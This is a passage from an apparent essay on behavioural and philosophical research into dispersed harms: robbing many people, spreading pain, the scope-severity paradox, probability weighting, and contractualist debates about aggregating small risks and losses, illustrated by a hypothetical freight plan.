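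Two further games in *Us and Them* held the total cost of each unit constant, so each payer's share shrank as the group grew. This is the purest form of a small loss spread across many people, but the researchers say only that the results fit their interpretation.

They also look for the pattern in medicine, where insurance spreads the cost of one patient's care across everyone who buys it. American doctors perform Caesarean sections more often on privately insured mothers than on uninsured ones. In Switzerland, doctors are less likely to replace a brand-name drug with a generic when the patient pays little of the price. Both facts would make sense if doctors cared about the patient's bill and hardly at all about the insurer's. But hospitals may also earn more from Caesareans, and patients who pay little may ask for the brand-name drug.

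### Taking from sixteen people at once

In the "One, Two, Many" experiment, about a quarter of the people who shared most generously with a single receiver took the maximum from the payers when the costs were large and dispersed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues designed the Big Robber game, which they published in 2022 and describe in *Selfish to the Masses*, to study this combination of generosity toward one person and selfishness toward many. The 640 participants, a standard student sample, first earned money in two-person games, such as dividing 10 euros with another person. Half of them, the robbers, then chose whether to take half, a third, a tenth or none of the earnings of 16 others. Taking half brought a robber about 100 euros.

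More than half of the robbers took the maximum, over 80 per cent took at least a third, and almost everyone took something. Yet in the two-player games, the same people gave money to partners who could not retaliate.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain this by inequality aversion, a dislike of having much more or much less than others, and assume that people compare themselves with the average of the others. If one of two people keeps all 10 units, that person has 100 per cent of the money and the other has none, a gap of 100 percentage points. If 17 people have 10 units each and one takes half of what each of the others has, the robber ends up with 90 of the 170 units, or 53 per cent, and each victim with 3 per cent. The gap is then 50 points, although the robber gains 80 units instead of 10.

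The argument also works if people compare amounts of money instead of shares. Suppose a person's satisfaction is their own money minus λ times the gap between it and the others' average, where λ measures how much they dislike being ahead. Everyone again starts with 10. Taking half of one person's money leaves the robber with 15 and the victim with 5, which raises the robber's satisfaction only if λ is below 0.5. Taking half from each of 16 people raises it for any λ below 80/85, or about 0.94. Someone with a λ of 0.7 would therefore rob the group of 16 but not the single person.

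This account doesn't require anyone to overlook the victims, because extra victims increase the robber's gain and barely change the comparison with the average victim. It also exposes a limit of the game. Robbers faced 16 victims and a large sum at the same time, so they might have been as ruthless towards one rich victim with 200 euros. The Munich game in which only the receiver gained doesn't have this problem, because the decider got nothing from a larger group. Inequality aversion of this kind can't explain why the mainly selfish students in that game went on taking from 40 payers.

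The main result held up when Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024) repeated the game with students in Innsbruck, in *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*. There, 68.3 per cent took the maximum, compared with 56.3 per cent in the original. The Innsbruck victims had been given the money by the experimenters instead of earning it, which may have made it easier to take. In an extension, robbers could take up to 100 per cent of the victims' money. Students who decided alone took 69.0 per cent on average and finance professionals 64.1 per cent, a gap that disappeared after the researchers adjusted for age, politics and other differences. Pairs who had to agree by text chat took about as much as individuals.

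### Choosing to spread pain

People also spread harm when, unlike robbers, they have no stake in it. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people to allocate time in a cold-pressor test, a standard way of causing pain with cold. In each of 150 trials, they chose whether one person or a group of three or four would face the test. The individual's time was always at least as long as each group member's, but never longer than the group's total. For example, the choice might be 60 seconds for one person or 30 seconds for each of four, a total of 120 seconds.

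Participants chose to give the pain to the group in 59 per cent of trials, and on average imposed about 68 seconds more total pain to spare the individual. In some trials, one option would take effect unless the participant acted. Participants showed no general preference for doing nothing, so reluctance to cause harm by acting doesn't explain the result.

A model that weighs both the harm to the worst-off person and the total harm predicted people's choices much better than a model that weighs only one. The model also had to include each person's threshold for how much harm to one individual is acceptable. People differed a good deal, and more than two fifths of the choices favored the smaller total over protecting the worst-off person.

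Unlike the students in Munich, these participants saw both options side by side and could compare the numbers. They still preferred to spread the pain, which suggests that some of them thought this was fairer. Bostyn and Roets (2022) found a similar preference in *Sequential decision-making impacts moral judgment*, five preregistered studies with 1,890 people. In most research on moral dilemmas, participants make a single decision about people who never appear again. Bostyn and Roets presented the same potential victims several times, and many participants tried to share the harm out among them.

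In one of these studies, some participants decided how many of six shocks to divert from a group to an individual. Diverting all six would minimise the harm, and diverting none would avoid causing any. But 32 per cent diverted exactly one, which doesn't split the shocks evenly either. Bostyn and Roets conclude that people balance several moral concerns instead of picking one.

Some people say that no number of small gains to others can outweigh one person's claim. *Us and Them* describes a 2010 survey by Cowell and others in which respondents considered cutting a poor person's income by £1 to give £100 to each of n rich people. About half rejected the cut however large n was, and the others accepted it if n was large enough.

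### Wrongs with one victim and wrongs with many

Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter McDonnell reported in 2011 that people judge a crime as less severe when it has more victims, which they called the scope-severity paradox. In their first study, people read about a financial adviser who had defrauded either two or three clients or dozens of them. According to *The 'scope-severity paradox'*, a Kellogg School of Management summary of the research, those who read about fewer victims judged the fraud more harshly and recommended a longer prison sentence. They could also describe a victim in more detail, naming three more traits. In the second study, people judged a company that sold tainted food more severely when they saw a photograph of one victim with her name and occupation.

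For the third study, Nordgren and McDonnell collected verdicts from 133 American court cases from 2000 to 2009 in which someone had negligently exposed people to asbestos, lead paint or toxic mould. Total damages fell as the number of people affected rose.

This is the only evidence here from decisions with serious consequences, but victims weren't assigned to cases at random, so the cases may differ in more than the number of victims. Asbestos can cause a fatal cancer, while mould in a block of flats may give 40 tenants a cough. If a court weighs every injury correctly and awards $3 million to one dying worker and $10,000 to each tenant, the tenants receive $400,000 in total, and damages fall as the number of victims rises. Most civil disputes also settle, and the large cases that go to trial may be the weaker ones. Separating these explanations from the paradox would require comparing cases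 with similar injuries.

Konis, Haran and colleagues (2016), in *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, kept the injury to each victim constant. In their first experiment, 127 people read about a dentist who went fishing and postponed the appointments of one, three or ten patients in pain. The table shows the average compensation readers considered sufficient for each patient, the implied total, and readers' support for suspending the dentist's licence and suing him.

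| Patients | Compensation for each | Implied total | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,562 | $2,562 | 5.72 |
| 3 | $981 | $2,943 | 3.23 |
| 10 | $1,444 | $14,444 | 4.15 |

Readers wanted to punish the dentist less when he had hurt more people, but they would have given ten patients more than five times as much compensation in total as one. They discounted each victim without treating harm to ten people as less serious than harm to one, which is the opposite of the pattern in the court cases. Their sadness, anger and sympathy hardly differed between the versions, so numbing doesn't seem to be the cause. Konis and colleagues suggested that readers may have punished the dentist with one patient more harshly because he could easily have treated that person and still gone fishing, which makes the neglect less excusable.

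They tried to remove that difference in a second experiment with 91 people. A financial adviser left work early without selling shares, and each affected client lost $2,500. Readers rated the harm to each client, the breach of trust and the adviser's guilt on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings averaged 6.34 when there was one client and 5.63 when there were five. Ratings did not differ reliably depending on whether the five clients knew one another, which makes it less likely that readers gave lower ratings because victims can comfort each other.

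In the third experiment, the victims were 81 Israeli students, who received false results on a reasoning test and then learned of the deception. Those who heard that everyone had been deceived rated its immorality 2.30 out of 5, while those who believed they were the only victim rated it 2.87. But the researchers had told the second group that they were deceived because of their personality scores. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from being the only victim and how much from being singled out for their personality.

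All three samples are small, and several of the main p values fall between 0.045 and 0.05. A larger study by Grolleau, Ibanez and Mzoughi (2020), *Is a 'Bad Individual' more Condemnable than Several 'Bad Individuals'?*, varied the number of wrongdoers instead of victims. Its 779 French respondents judged each fraudster about the same whether there was one, two or 30. Close to half gave the highest possible rating, though, which would have hidden some differences.

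### Small chances that feel large

In all of these experiments the victims' losses were certain. When a policy instead spreads a risk across many people, there is also a psychological reason to expect that dividing the harm will make it feel worse.

People choosing between gambles usually act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large probabilities smaller. Economists call this probability weighting and describe it with a function w(p), the weight a person gives to a probability p. Heidari and colleagues apply it to policies that must impose a fixed amount of harm on a population. They add up w(p) over everyone at risk and call the sum the perceived harm.

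Their example is a single harm that must fall on one of 100 people. The policymaker could assign it to one person, Bob, or toss a coin between Bob and Chloe, or hold a lottery among all 100. The expected harm is one victim in every case. To see how the perceived harm changes, take the function that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated for losses in 1992:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.69

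For a chance of 1 per cent, p^γ is 0.0417 and (1 − p)^γ is 0.9931. Their sum, raised to the power of 1/0.69, is 1.051, so w(0.01) is 0.0417/1.051, or about 0.04. People therefore weigh a 1 per cent chance of death as if it were about 4 per cent. If 100 people each face that chance, people give the one expected death the weight of about four.

| People at risk | Chance for each | Weight for each | Perceived deaths |
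|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.17 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.04 | 3.97 |

Perceived harm is lowest when two people share the risk equally. Heidari and colleagues prove that this also holds for the standard form of the weighting function proposed by the economist Drazen Prelec. Splitting the risk between two people lowers the perceived harm because people underweight a 50 per cent chance. Splitting it further puts each person's risk in the range that people overweight. The size of the effect depends on the function. With a typical curvature of 0.65, Prelec's function gives 6.7 perceived deaths for 100 people, compared with 4 under the first function.

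Heidari and colleagues see traces of this in the American military draft. Before the government introduced a lottery, men could be called up at any time from 18 to 26 and lived with the uncertainty throughout. The later system gave the highest priority to men in the year they turned 20, which concentrated the risk on fewer people at a time. The example is suggestive, but a government might also make this change to help young men plan their education and work.

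The sum of the weights can represent the worry of the people at risk, each of whom feels their own 1 per cent chance of dying as 4 per cent. It can also represent the judgment of an outsider who considers the 100 people one by one and adds up the results. Outsiders who behave like the deciders in Munich would instead picture one typical person with a 1 per cent chance of dying, and the same weighting function then gives a very different answer.

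| How someone judges the harm | Bob dies for certain | 100 people face a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up the weighted chance of every person | 1 | 3.97 |
| Pictures one typical person at risk | 1 | 0.04 |
| Considers only the expected number of deaths | 1 | 1 |

Most people probably fall somewhere between the first two rows. If concern grows with the number of people as N^β, the lottery among 100 feels like 100^β × 0.04 deaths, which exceeds Bob's one death only if β is above about 0.70. With Andreoni's exponent of 0.68, the lottery would seem almost as serious as Bob's death, but with the exponent near 0 from Munich, it would seem far less serious.

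### When sharing a risk makes it feel worse

Overweighting of small probabilities should therefore determine the judgment when the people at risk are the ones judging. Each person considers only their own probability, and their answers are then added up, for example when residents vote on a waste site or say what they would pay to be safe. An outsider who reads a summary of the whole policy is more likely to picture a typical victim, and then a shared risk should seem less serious than a concentrated one.

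Jenni and Loewenstein's pair of cases about contaminated yoghurt was flawed, but it comes closest to a test with outsiders. Adding up the weighted chances of death gives about 40 perceived deaths among the 1,000 buyers at risk, compared with 10 among the certain victims. But most people who rated the cases separately treated them as equal, and most of the rest favoured the certain victims. This is limited evidence that people judge such harm by the typical person affected rather than by the sum.

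Tversky and Kahneman estimated their function from gambles with chances of 1 per cent or more, and it gives implausible results far below that. It would assign each resident's 1 in 2 million risk from the freight plan's exhaust a weight of about 1 in 22,000, so the 2 expected deaths would feel like 180. Some residents may well react that strongly to a risk they have just read about. Others will treat it as zero, and the function can't predict who will do which.

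Probability weighting doesn't apply to the freight plan's traffic delays, because every commuter is certain to lose the three minutes and a certainty has a weight of 1. The evidence from the students who paid in Munich applies much more directly. A reviewer who judges as they did will consider a delay to 4 million people little worse than the same delay to three people.

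## Whether giving dispersed harms less weight is a mistake

A reviewer who finds a three-minute delay to 4 million people little worse than the same delay to three people has made a mistake only if delays to different people add up. Utilitarians believe they do, because they hold that the right action is the one with the greatest expected total well-being. On this view, a harm counts the same however many people share it, and most of the patterns in the earlier experiments are errors. Many other philosophers deny that harms to different people add up like this, and some of them would still discount dispersed harms after careful thought.

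Their reasons differ for dispersed risks, such as the freight plan's exhaust, and dispersed small losses, such as its traffic delays.

### Why a tiny risk might give only a weak complaint

The main rival to utilitarianism in this debate is contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A contractualist holds that an action is right if the person acting could justify it to everyone it affects. People may object only on their own behalf, so the decision depends on the strongest complaint any one person has, not on the total loss. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as Ann's, so a contractualist saves Ann, however many headaches there are.

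Risk complicates matters for contractualists, who have to decide how strongly a person can complain about a small chance of death. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick proposed that the strength of the complaint depends on the person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, a position called ex ante contractualism. A complaint against a 1-in-1,000 chance of death is then a thousandth as strong as one against certain death.

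In Frick's main example, which Rüger retells, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Another, the chancy vaccine, gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. The argument for the chancy vaccine has four steps.

1. Take one child, Ann, and consider only her interests. Suppose full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The paralysing vaccine gives her 8 for certain, and the chancy vaccine gives her 0.999 × 10, or 9.99 on average. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the chancy vaccine.
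2. Every other child faces the same odds, so the same reasoning holds for each of them.
3. If an option gives every person better prospects than any alternative does, the doctors can justify it to each person, including those who later die.
4. The doctors should therefore use the chancy vaccine, although about 1,000 children will probably die.

This argument does not involve adding one child's benefit to another's. Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, defends a similar conclusion by arguing that a dealing with a group can consist of many dealings with individuals, each in that individual's expected interest.

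The argument may justify the freight plan's exhaust. In an earlier example, each resident would pay $5 a year to remove a 1-in-2-million risk of death. If cheaper freight cuts every resident's shopping bill by $20 a year, each gains more than they would pay to avoid the risk, although the exhaust will kill about two residents a year. But the argument works only if the benefit and the risk fall on the same people. A resident who saves nothing can still complain, as can one with lung disease whose risk is 50 times the average. A reviewer who sees only the average risk can't tell whether such people exist.

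The choice is harder when helping some people leaves others at risk. In Frick's version of the trapped-miner case, a company can rescue Jones, who will otherwise die, or spend the money on safety work that would cut each of 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent. Frick argues for the rescue.

1. A person who will certainly die without help has a stronger claim to it than a person whose risk of death it would cut from 3 to 1 per cent.
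2. Each of the 100 miners has only the weaker claim, and the presence of the other 99 does not strengthen it.
3. The claims of different people do not add up.
4. Jones therefore has the strongest claim, and the company should rescue Jones, although the safety work would save two lives on average.

Suppose the freight planners could save the resident by the depot if they moved it to the edge of the city, but the longer journeys would double the exhaust. That would add two expected deaths a year but raise each person's yearly risk by only 1 in 2 million. By Frick's argument, the planners should move the depot.

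Frick accepts that ex ante contractualism "goes too far" in some cases. If the mine had 1,000 other workers, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick thinks other reasons, such as the much greater loss of life, should then prevail. Ten years of the extra exhaust would also kill 20 people, so the reviewer of the freight plan could not rely on the argument for long.

Public health has long faced the same conflict, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called the prevention paradox. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes it as a tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John finds that ex ante contractualism matches people's intuitions in many such cases, but perhaps not all, and that it may not provide a complete ethics of risk.

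### Someone will die, though nobody knows who

Frick distinguishes between knowing that someone will die and there being someone whom we know will die. Critics doubt that this distinction can justify letting more people die. Otsuka argues that we should discount a complaint by the chance that someone will suffer the harm, rather than by each particular person's chance (*Risking Life and Limb*, in Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, eds, *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, 2015). This approach, which judges by the foreseeable outcome, is called ex post contractualism. The exhaust has about an 86 per cent chance of killing at least one resident in any given year, and over ten years a death is practically certain. On Otsuka's method, the complaint of whoever dies is nearly as strong as that of the resident by the depot.

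Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, uses two lotteries to show an awkward consequence of this. In one, 99 million people each hold one of 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the drawn ticket dies. You can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. An ex post contractualist has to stop the lottery, because there is a 99 per cent chance that someone will die. In the other lottery, only Bill holds a ticket. Most people would prevent the broken fingers and leave Bill with a 1-in-100-million risk of death, since even driving someone to hospital for a broken finger puts pedestrians at some small risk. But Bill's risk is the same in both lotteries. If his complaint is too weak to count when he alone holds a ticket, it is hard to see why it should become strong when other people hold tickets too, unless complaints can be added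 together after all.

In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried argues that rules against adding up harms across people either turn into a form of adding up or forbid ordinary risky activities. Under a strict ex post rule, for example, nobody could drive for small conveniences, because a year of such driving is certain to kill someone.

It may also matter whether it is already settled who the victim will be. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) explores this with three of Otsuka's cases. In each, the government can avert a disaster in one of two ways. Under one option, Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, loses his leg. Under the other, 40 million Californians each face a 1-in-40-million chance of death. The cases differ in how the deaths come about, and the table shows which option each view favours or permits.

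| Case | How a Californian would die | Frick's view | Steuwer's view | Otsuka's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | One person has a gene that makes the dust fatal, but nobody knows who | Expose the Californians | Take Bob's leg | Take Bob's leg |
| Wheel | A random wheel picks exactly one person | Expose the Californians | Expose the Californians | Take Bob's leg |
| Guns | Each person faces a separate random gun, so nobody or several people may die | Expose the Californians | Expose the Californians | Take Bob's leg |

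Steuwer's position lies between the other two. In Dust, one particular Californian already faces certain death, whether or not anyone can name that person, and so has a full-strength complaint. In Wheel and Guns, nobody faces certain death until the wheel spins or the guns fire.

The exhaust is hard to place in this table. Its risks to different residents may be independent, as in Guns, but heart or lung disease may already determine who is vulnerable, as in Dust. *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (Hare 2012) starts from the thought that wrongdoing often wrongs a particular person, such as someone who is fed contaminated meat or whose SOS is ignored. If it is already settled which residents the exhaust will kill, the city may wrong those residents. If there is no fact about who would have lived without the lorries, the victims are what Żuradzki calls statistical individuals in the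 strict sense, and it is hard to name anyone whom the city wrongs. Otsuka argues that even then the case for preventing the greater harm is as strong as before. His position is easier for a reviewer to apply, because Steuwer's verdict would depend on a fact that no doctor could establish.

Rüger challenges Frick's view with a case in which it is already settled who would die, but nobody knows who it is. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must let him fire either at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which will leave each of those people with a slight but permanent disfigurement. Full health is worth 10, and life with the disfigurement is worth 9.5. When you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will save Zeta. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who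 is where. Each hostage then has a 1 in 26 chance of being killed if the villain fires at the ordinary box, and a 25 in 26 chance of being disfigured if he fires at the others.

- If he fires at the ordinary box: 25/26 × 10 = 9.62.
- If he fires at the other 25: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52.

Every hostage has better prospects if the villain kills the person in the ordinary box, so Frick's view allows it. Rüger objects that this sacrifices a life to spare many people a minor harm, which is the kind of aggregation contractualists set out to avoid. The verdict reverses with fewer than 20 people in heavy boxes, and 20 is exactly the number at which their losses of 0.5 each add up to the loss of 10 from a death. This supports the objection, since ex ante contractualism gives the same answer as a utilitarian sum when nobody knows who is who.

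Victims can also become identified after a decision. Rüger imagines two vaccines, each certain to fail a different group of 1,000 unknown children. The doctors pick one at random and then learn which children it will fail. Rüger thinks they have no reason to switch, because switching would only move the deaths to 1,000 other children. On Frick's view, each identified child's complaint has become about 1,000 times stronger. Better medical data could also strengthen the complaints of the exhaust's victims without changing how many die.

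### Small risks that add up

Another objection to discounting small risks is that people take them again and again. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that "we can usually ignore a very small chance", but not if it affects very many people or if people take it very many times. Both exceptions apply to the exhaust, which affects 4 million people every year.

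Frick's view can account for repetition when the risks fall on the same person. Over 50 years, a resident's risk from the exhaust comes to about 1 in 40,000. If the city approved 100 similar plans, the risk would come to about 1 in 400, which would give the resident a serious complaint. A reviewer who considers each plan separately would never notice that complaint, because each plan adds only 1 in 2 million a year.

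The view has more trouble with risks that fall on different people. Francis imagines a lottery that will kill 800 of 8 million New Yorkers. You can save either those 800 or one known Californian, Ted. Each New Yorker's risk is 1 in 10,000, so on the ex ante view you should save Ted. Francis considers this plainly wrong. Frick would answer that reasons of well-being can outweigh the complaints of individuals, but Francis replies that if those reasons already give the right answer in such cases, the complaints are unnecessary. Francis instead treats a small risk of death as a claim that can compete with a certain death, so enough small risks can outweigh it.

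Some philosophers defend a preference for identified victims on other grounds. Verweij's chapter in the 2015 volume, *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, examines the practice of rescuing identified people in peril even when the money could do more good elsewhere. Verweij argues that contractualism can't justify this practice but solidarity within a community might, though that argument has limited relevance to health budgets. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), Daniels holds that reasonable people can differ about favouring identified victims.

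The disagreement is narrower than it looks. A reviewer can appeal to Frick to justify giving the resident's near-certain death more weight than one expected death from exhaust, but not to justify ignoring 20 such deaths, which Frick would count.

### Why small losses might not add up

The traffic delays raise a different question, because nobody will lose more than a few minutes a day. In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek denied that the number of people should count at all, even when choosing between saving one life and saving several. A common reason for doubting that suffering can be added up is that nobody experiences the total. Rüger quotes the writer C. S. Lewis, who pointed out that if two people in a room have equally bad toothaches, nobody in the room has a toothache twice as bad.

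Scanlon does not go as far as Taurek. When the strongest complaints on each side are equal, he lets the numbers break the tie, so rescuers should save five people rather than one. But he denies that many trivial complaints can outweigh a serious one. In his best-known example, a technician named Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Freeing Jones would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for about 15 minutes for millions of viewers. Scanlon would free him however many people are watching.

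The choice between preventing the traffic delays and preventing the death of the resident by the depot looks similar to the broadcast case. The delays add up to about 8,300 person-years each year, or roughly 100 lifetimes of 80 years, but no commuter loses anything comparable to a life. A follower of Scanlon could know the total and still refuse to weigh it against the resident's death.

Francis points out that someone who never adds up unequal losses can't hold that it is more important to stop a million people each breaking one leg than to stop one person breaking both. Many philosophers therefore accept limited aggregation, on which only harms of comparable seriousness add up. Alex Voorhoeve proposed the leading version in 2014, and Kneer and Viehoff set it out in *Partial Aggregation* roughly as follows.

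1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. The claim is stronger the more that person would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
2. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough in comparison with the strongest claim that competes with it.
3. The right choice satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

Voorhoeve counts a lesser harm as relevant against a death only if a person may avoid that harm themselves instead of saving a stranger's life. A person may refuse to give up a leg to save a stranger, so many lost legs can together outweigh a death. No number of mild migraines can, because a person may not let a stranger die to avoid one.

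By Voorhoeve's test, three minutes in traffic is irrelevant to a death, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a three-minute wait. But three minutes a day is 18 hours a year, or about 23 full days over 30 years, and it is less obvious that everyone must give up that much time to save one stranger. Anyone applying the test has to decide which period to count, and it seems fairest to count each person's total loss under the plan.

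The delays also count in full against losses of similar size. If the plan's only benefit were to save a thousand businesses an hour a week each, Voorhoeve would add up everyone's time, and the commuters' 200,000 hours a day would easily outweigh the businesses' savings. In the Munich experiments, each payer lost as much as the receiver gained, so the triviality of each loss could not justify ignoring the number of payers.

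Limited aggregation can also lead to circular choices. Suppose that curing 1,000 moderate illnesses outweighs saving one life, and curing a million minor ailments outweighs curing the 1,000 moderate illnesses. Voorhoeve would save the life rather than cure the million ailments, because minor ailments are relevant when they compete with a moderate illness but not when they compete with a death. Defenders accept that a claim's relevance depends on what competes with it, while critics see the circle as a sign of irrationality. Kneer and Viehoff also report Fried's complaint that the theory doesn't say precisely which harms are relevant or how many of them outweigh a death.

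### From deaths to headaches

In 1998 the philosopher Alastair Norcross used a short chain of comparisons to argue that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Each comparison, as Dougherty sets it out, seems easy to accept.

1. It is better for one person to die than for 5 million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death. On average the risks would kill five people, and the chance that nobody would die is less than 1 per cent.
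2. It is better for 5 million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death than for each of them to have a moderate headache for 24 hours. A person with a headache may sensibly drive to the pharmacy for a painkiller, although driving carries a risk of about this kind, and the same is true for each of the 5 million.
3. It is therefore better for one person to die than for 5 million people to have the headaches.

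A similar chain applies to the freight plan. Suppose residents value an hour of their time at $10. Someone who would pay $5 to remove a 1-in-2-million risk would pay about $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, and about $180 to avoid 18 hours in traffic, so they would rather run the larger risk than sit in the traffic. If all 4 million residents ran that risk, about 40 would die each year. One death is better than 40, and the residents prefer the risk to the delay, so it is better for the resident by the depot to die than for everyone to sit in the traffic.

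Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a step in the argument. Ex ante contractualists can deny that one death is better than the 5 million small risks, because the person who would certainly die has the strongest complaint. Ex post contractualists can deny that the risks are better than the headaches, because someone will almost certainly die. The two camps would thus avoid the conclusion by taking opposite views of dispersed risk. Others deny that "better than" is transitive, or that outcomes have an overall goodness.

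Dougherty therefore rebuilt the argument in terms of what a person may do. Suppose someone has swallowed poison and you have two antidotes. The first will certainly save the person but leave a headache. The second will also cure the headache, but there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it will do nothing and the person will die. Most people would think you may give the second. If you may give it to one person, you may apparently give it to the next, and so on for any number of people. Over a long enough series, about one person in every billion will almost certainly die, while the others lose their headaches. If you may knowingly bring that about, it seems you may also cure a billion headaches rather than save a life.

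Parfit's remark about very small chances suggests a possible solution: deny that you may keep taking the risk indefinitely. But then what you may do depends on the number of people, a conclusion that opponents of adding up harms wanted to resist. Dougherty does not choose between the two intuitions and admits to having found no satisfactory way to reconcile them.

Parfit argues against ignoring small effects in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a thousand torturers who each have one victim and turn a switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but together the turns cause agony. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once for every one of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet each torturer can claim that nobody felt any difference from his button. Parfit concludes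 that they still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people.

The torturers' small effects accumulate in the same victims, who suffer the total. The headaches, and the traffic delays from a single plan, fall on different people, so someone can condemn the torturers and still agree with Scanlon about the broadcast. Parfit's example applies more directly to a series of plans. If a city approved 40 plans that each delayed everyone by three minutes a day, each resident would lose two hours a day, though anyone reviewing a single plan would have approved a loss of only three minutes. Parfit's example also applies to the exhaust, where no single lorry makes a detectable difference.

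### What people without philosophical training accept

Kelman and Kreps (2014), in *Playing with Trolleys*, asked people about two dilemmas. In one, you can divert a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of several. In the other, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy person off a bridge into its path. Respondents rejected Taurek's claim that the number of victims is irrelevant. But few thought anyone had an unqualified duty to divert the trolley, and their willingness to permit it depended on whether it would harm relatives or identifiable people.

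Kneer and Viehoff asked about unequal harms. A doctor can open an operating room that treats either ten patients a quarter with a serious condition or a larger number with a milder one. Participants said how many milder cases would justify the second choice, or that no number would. The table shows the percentage who said no number would.

| Treat ten patients with | Against constant headaches from a benign tumour | Against a damaged knee | Against a small cyst on the hand |
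|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal appendicitis | 68 | 82 | 94 |
| The benign tumour | – | 56 | 82 |
| The damaged knee | – | – | 86 |

Overall, 58 per cent refused to let numbers count in some comparisons but not in others, 39 per cent refused in all six, and 3 per cent never refused. The sample was small because only 77 of the 127 participants passed the checks. It was also easier to tick "no number" than to work out a figure, which may have raised the refusal rates. Earlier studies with different questions mostly found that around a third of participants reject adding up minor harms. Even so, it would be hard to argue that most people are utilitarians who calculate badly.

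Popular agreement doesn't show that the judgment is sound. Parfit and the philosopher John Broome have warned that intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable, and someone who can't imagine a billion cysts may answer as if there were only a few thousand. Voorhoeve's more respectable explanation is that people sympathise with each person in turn and see that nobody could decently put avoiding a cyst before saving a stranger's life. Kneer and Viehoff tested this by asking people when they could justifiably put themselves first. The answers did not correlate significantly with their judgments about which claims were relevant. Voorhoeve's principle may still be correct, but it doesn't seem to explain people's judgments.

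### Judgments that no side defends

What is right in two cases should not depend on the order in which people see them or whether they see them together. Kelman and Kreps found that when people considered the two trolley dilemmas together, many became less willing to divert the trolley and moved towards the view that sacrificing one person is wrong in both. People may have good reason to change their minds when they see that two of their judgments conflict, but then their earlier answer was mistaken, and someone who saw only one dilemma would never discover the mistake.

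A photograph of a child whose illness was already known raised pledges in one early experiment but not in its larger retest. The photograph changes neither the child's prospects nor the number of other children in danger, so none of the philosophers discussed here would give it any weight. Nor would they give weight to describing the harm in different units or relative to a different reference group, since that changes nothing for the people harmed.

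Giving no extra weight to a larger harm can be defensible when more people face the same risk, but not when each person's risk rises. If the freight plan covered 100 cities instead of one, each resident's risk would stay at 1 in 2 million, and a follower of Frick could hold that nobody's complaint was any stronger. But if dirtier lorries raised the deaths in one city from 2 a year to 200, each resident's risk would rise to 1 in 20,000. Frick's view and the utilitarian sum both make the harm 100 times as serious, so neither supports a reviewer who objects no more strongly to the dirtier lorries.

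## What reviewers notice when they approve a plan

Doctors, drug regulators and pollution officials regularly approve things that help some people and hurt others. Their decisions are closer to a plan reviewer's than those in the charity experiments, because a donor decides how much to give and never has to let a harm go ahead. The comparison is still imperfect, since none of these people worked from a summary written by an AI agent.

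### One patient or a thousand

In 1990 Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky reported that doctors decide differently for one patient than for a group of similar patients. Doctors who imagined a single patient were more likely to order a cheap extra test for a rare but treatable condition, and to see the patient in person rather than follow up by telephone. They were also less willing to raise organ donation with a dead patient's family. Students who read about one woman with a blood condition were also more likely than those who read about many such women to recommend a treatment that was risky but beneficial on average.

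Later researchers mostly failed to find the gap. In *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*, Dekay, Nickerson and colleagues (2000) gave the blood-condition case to 1,013 prospective jurors. They varied the number of patients, whether the odds were stated as probabilities or frequencies, and the wording of the answers. None of these had a statistically significant effect on how strongly people recommended the treatment. But people who saw the reworded answers were more likely to recommend it for the group than for the individual, the reverse of the 1990 result. The number of patients accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in answers in the original study and about a third of 1 per cent in the exact repeat. Hux, Levinton and Naylor had already found in 1994 that doctors were about as willing to prescribe a drug to one patient as to recommend it in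 a guideline.

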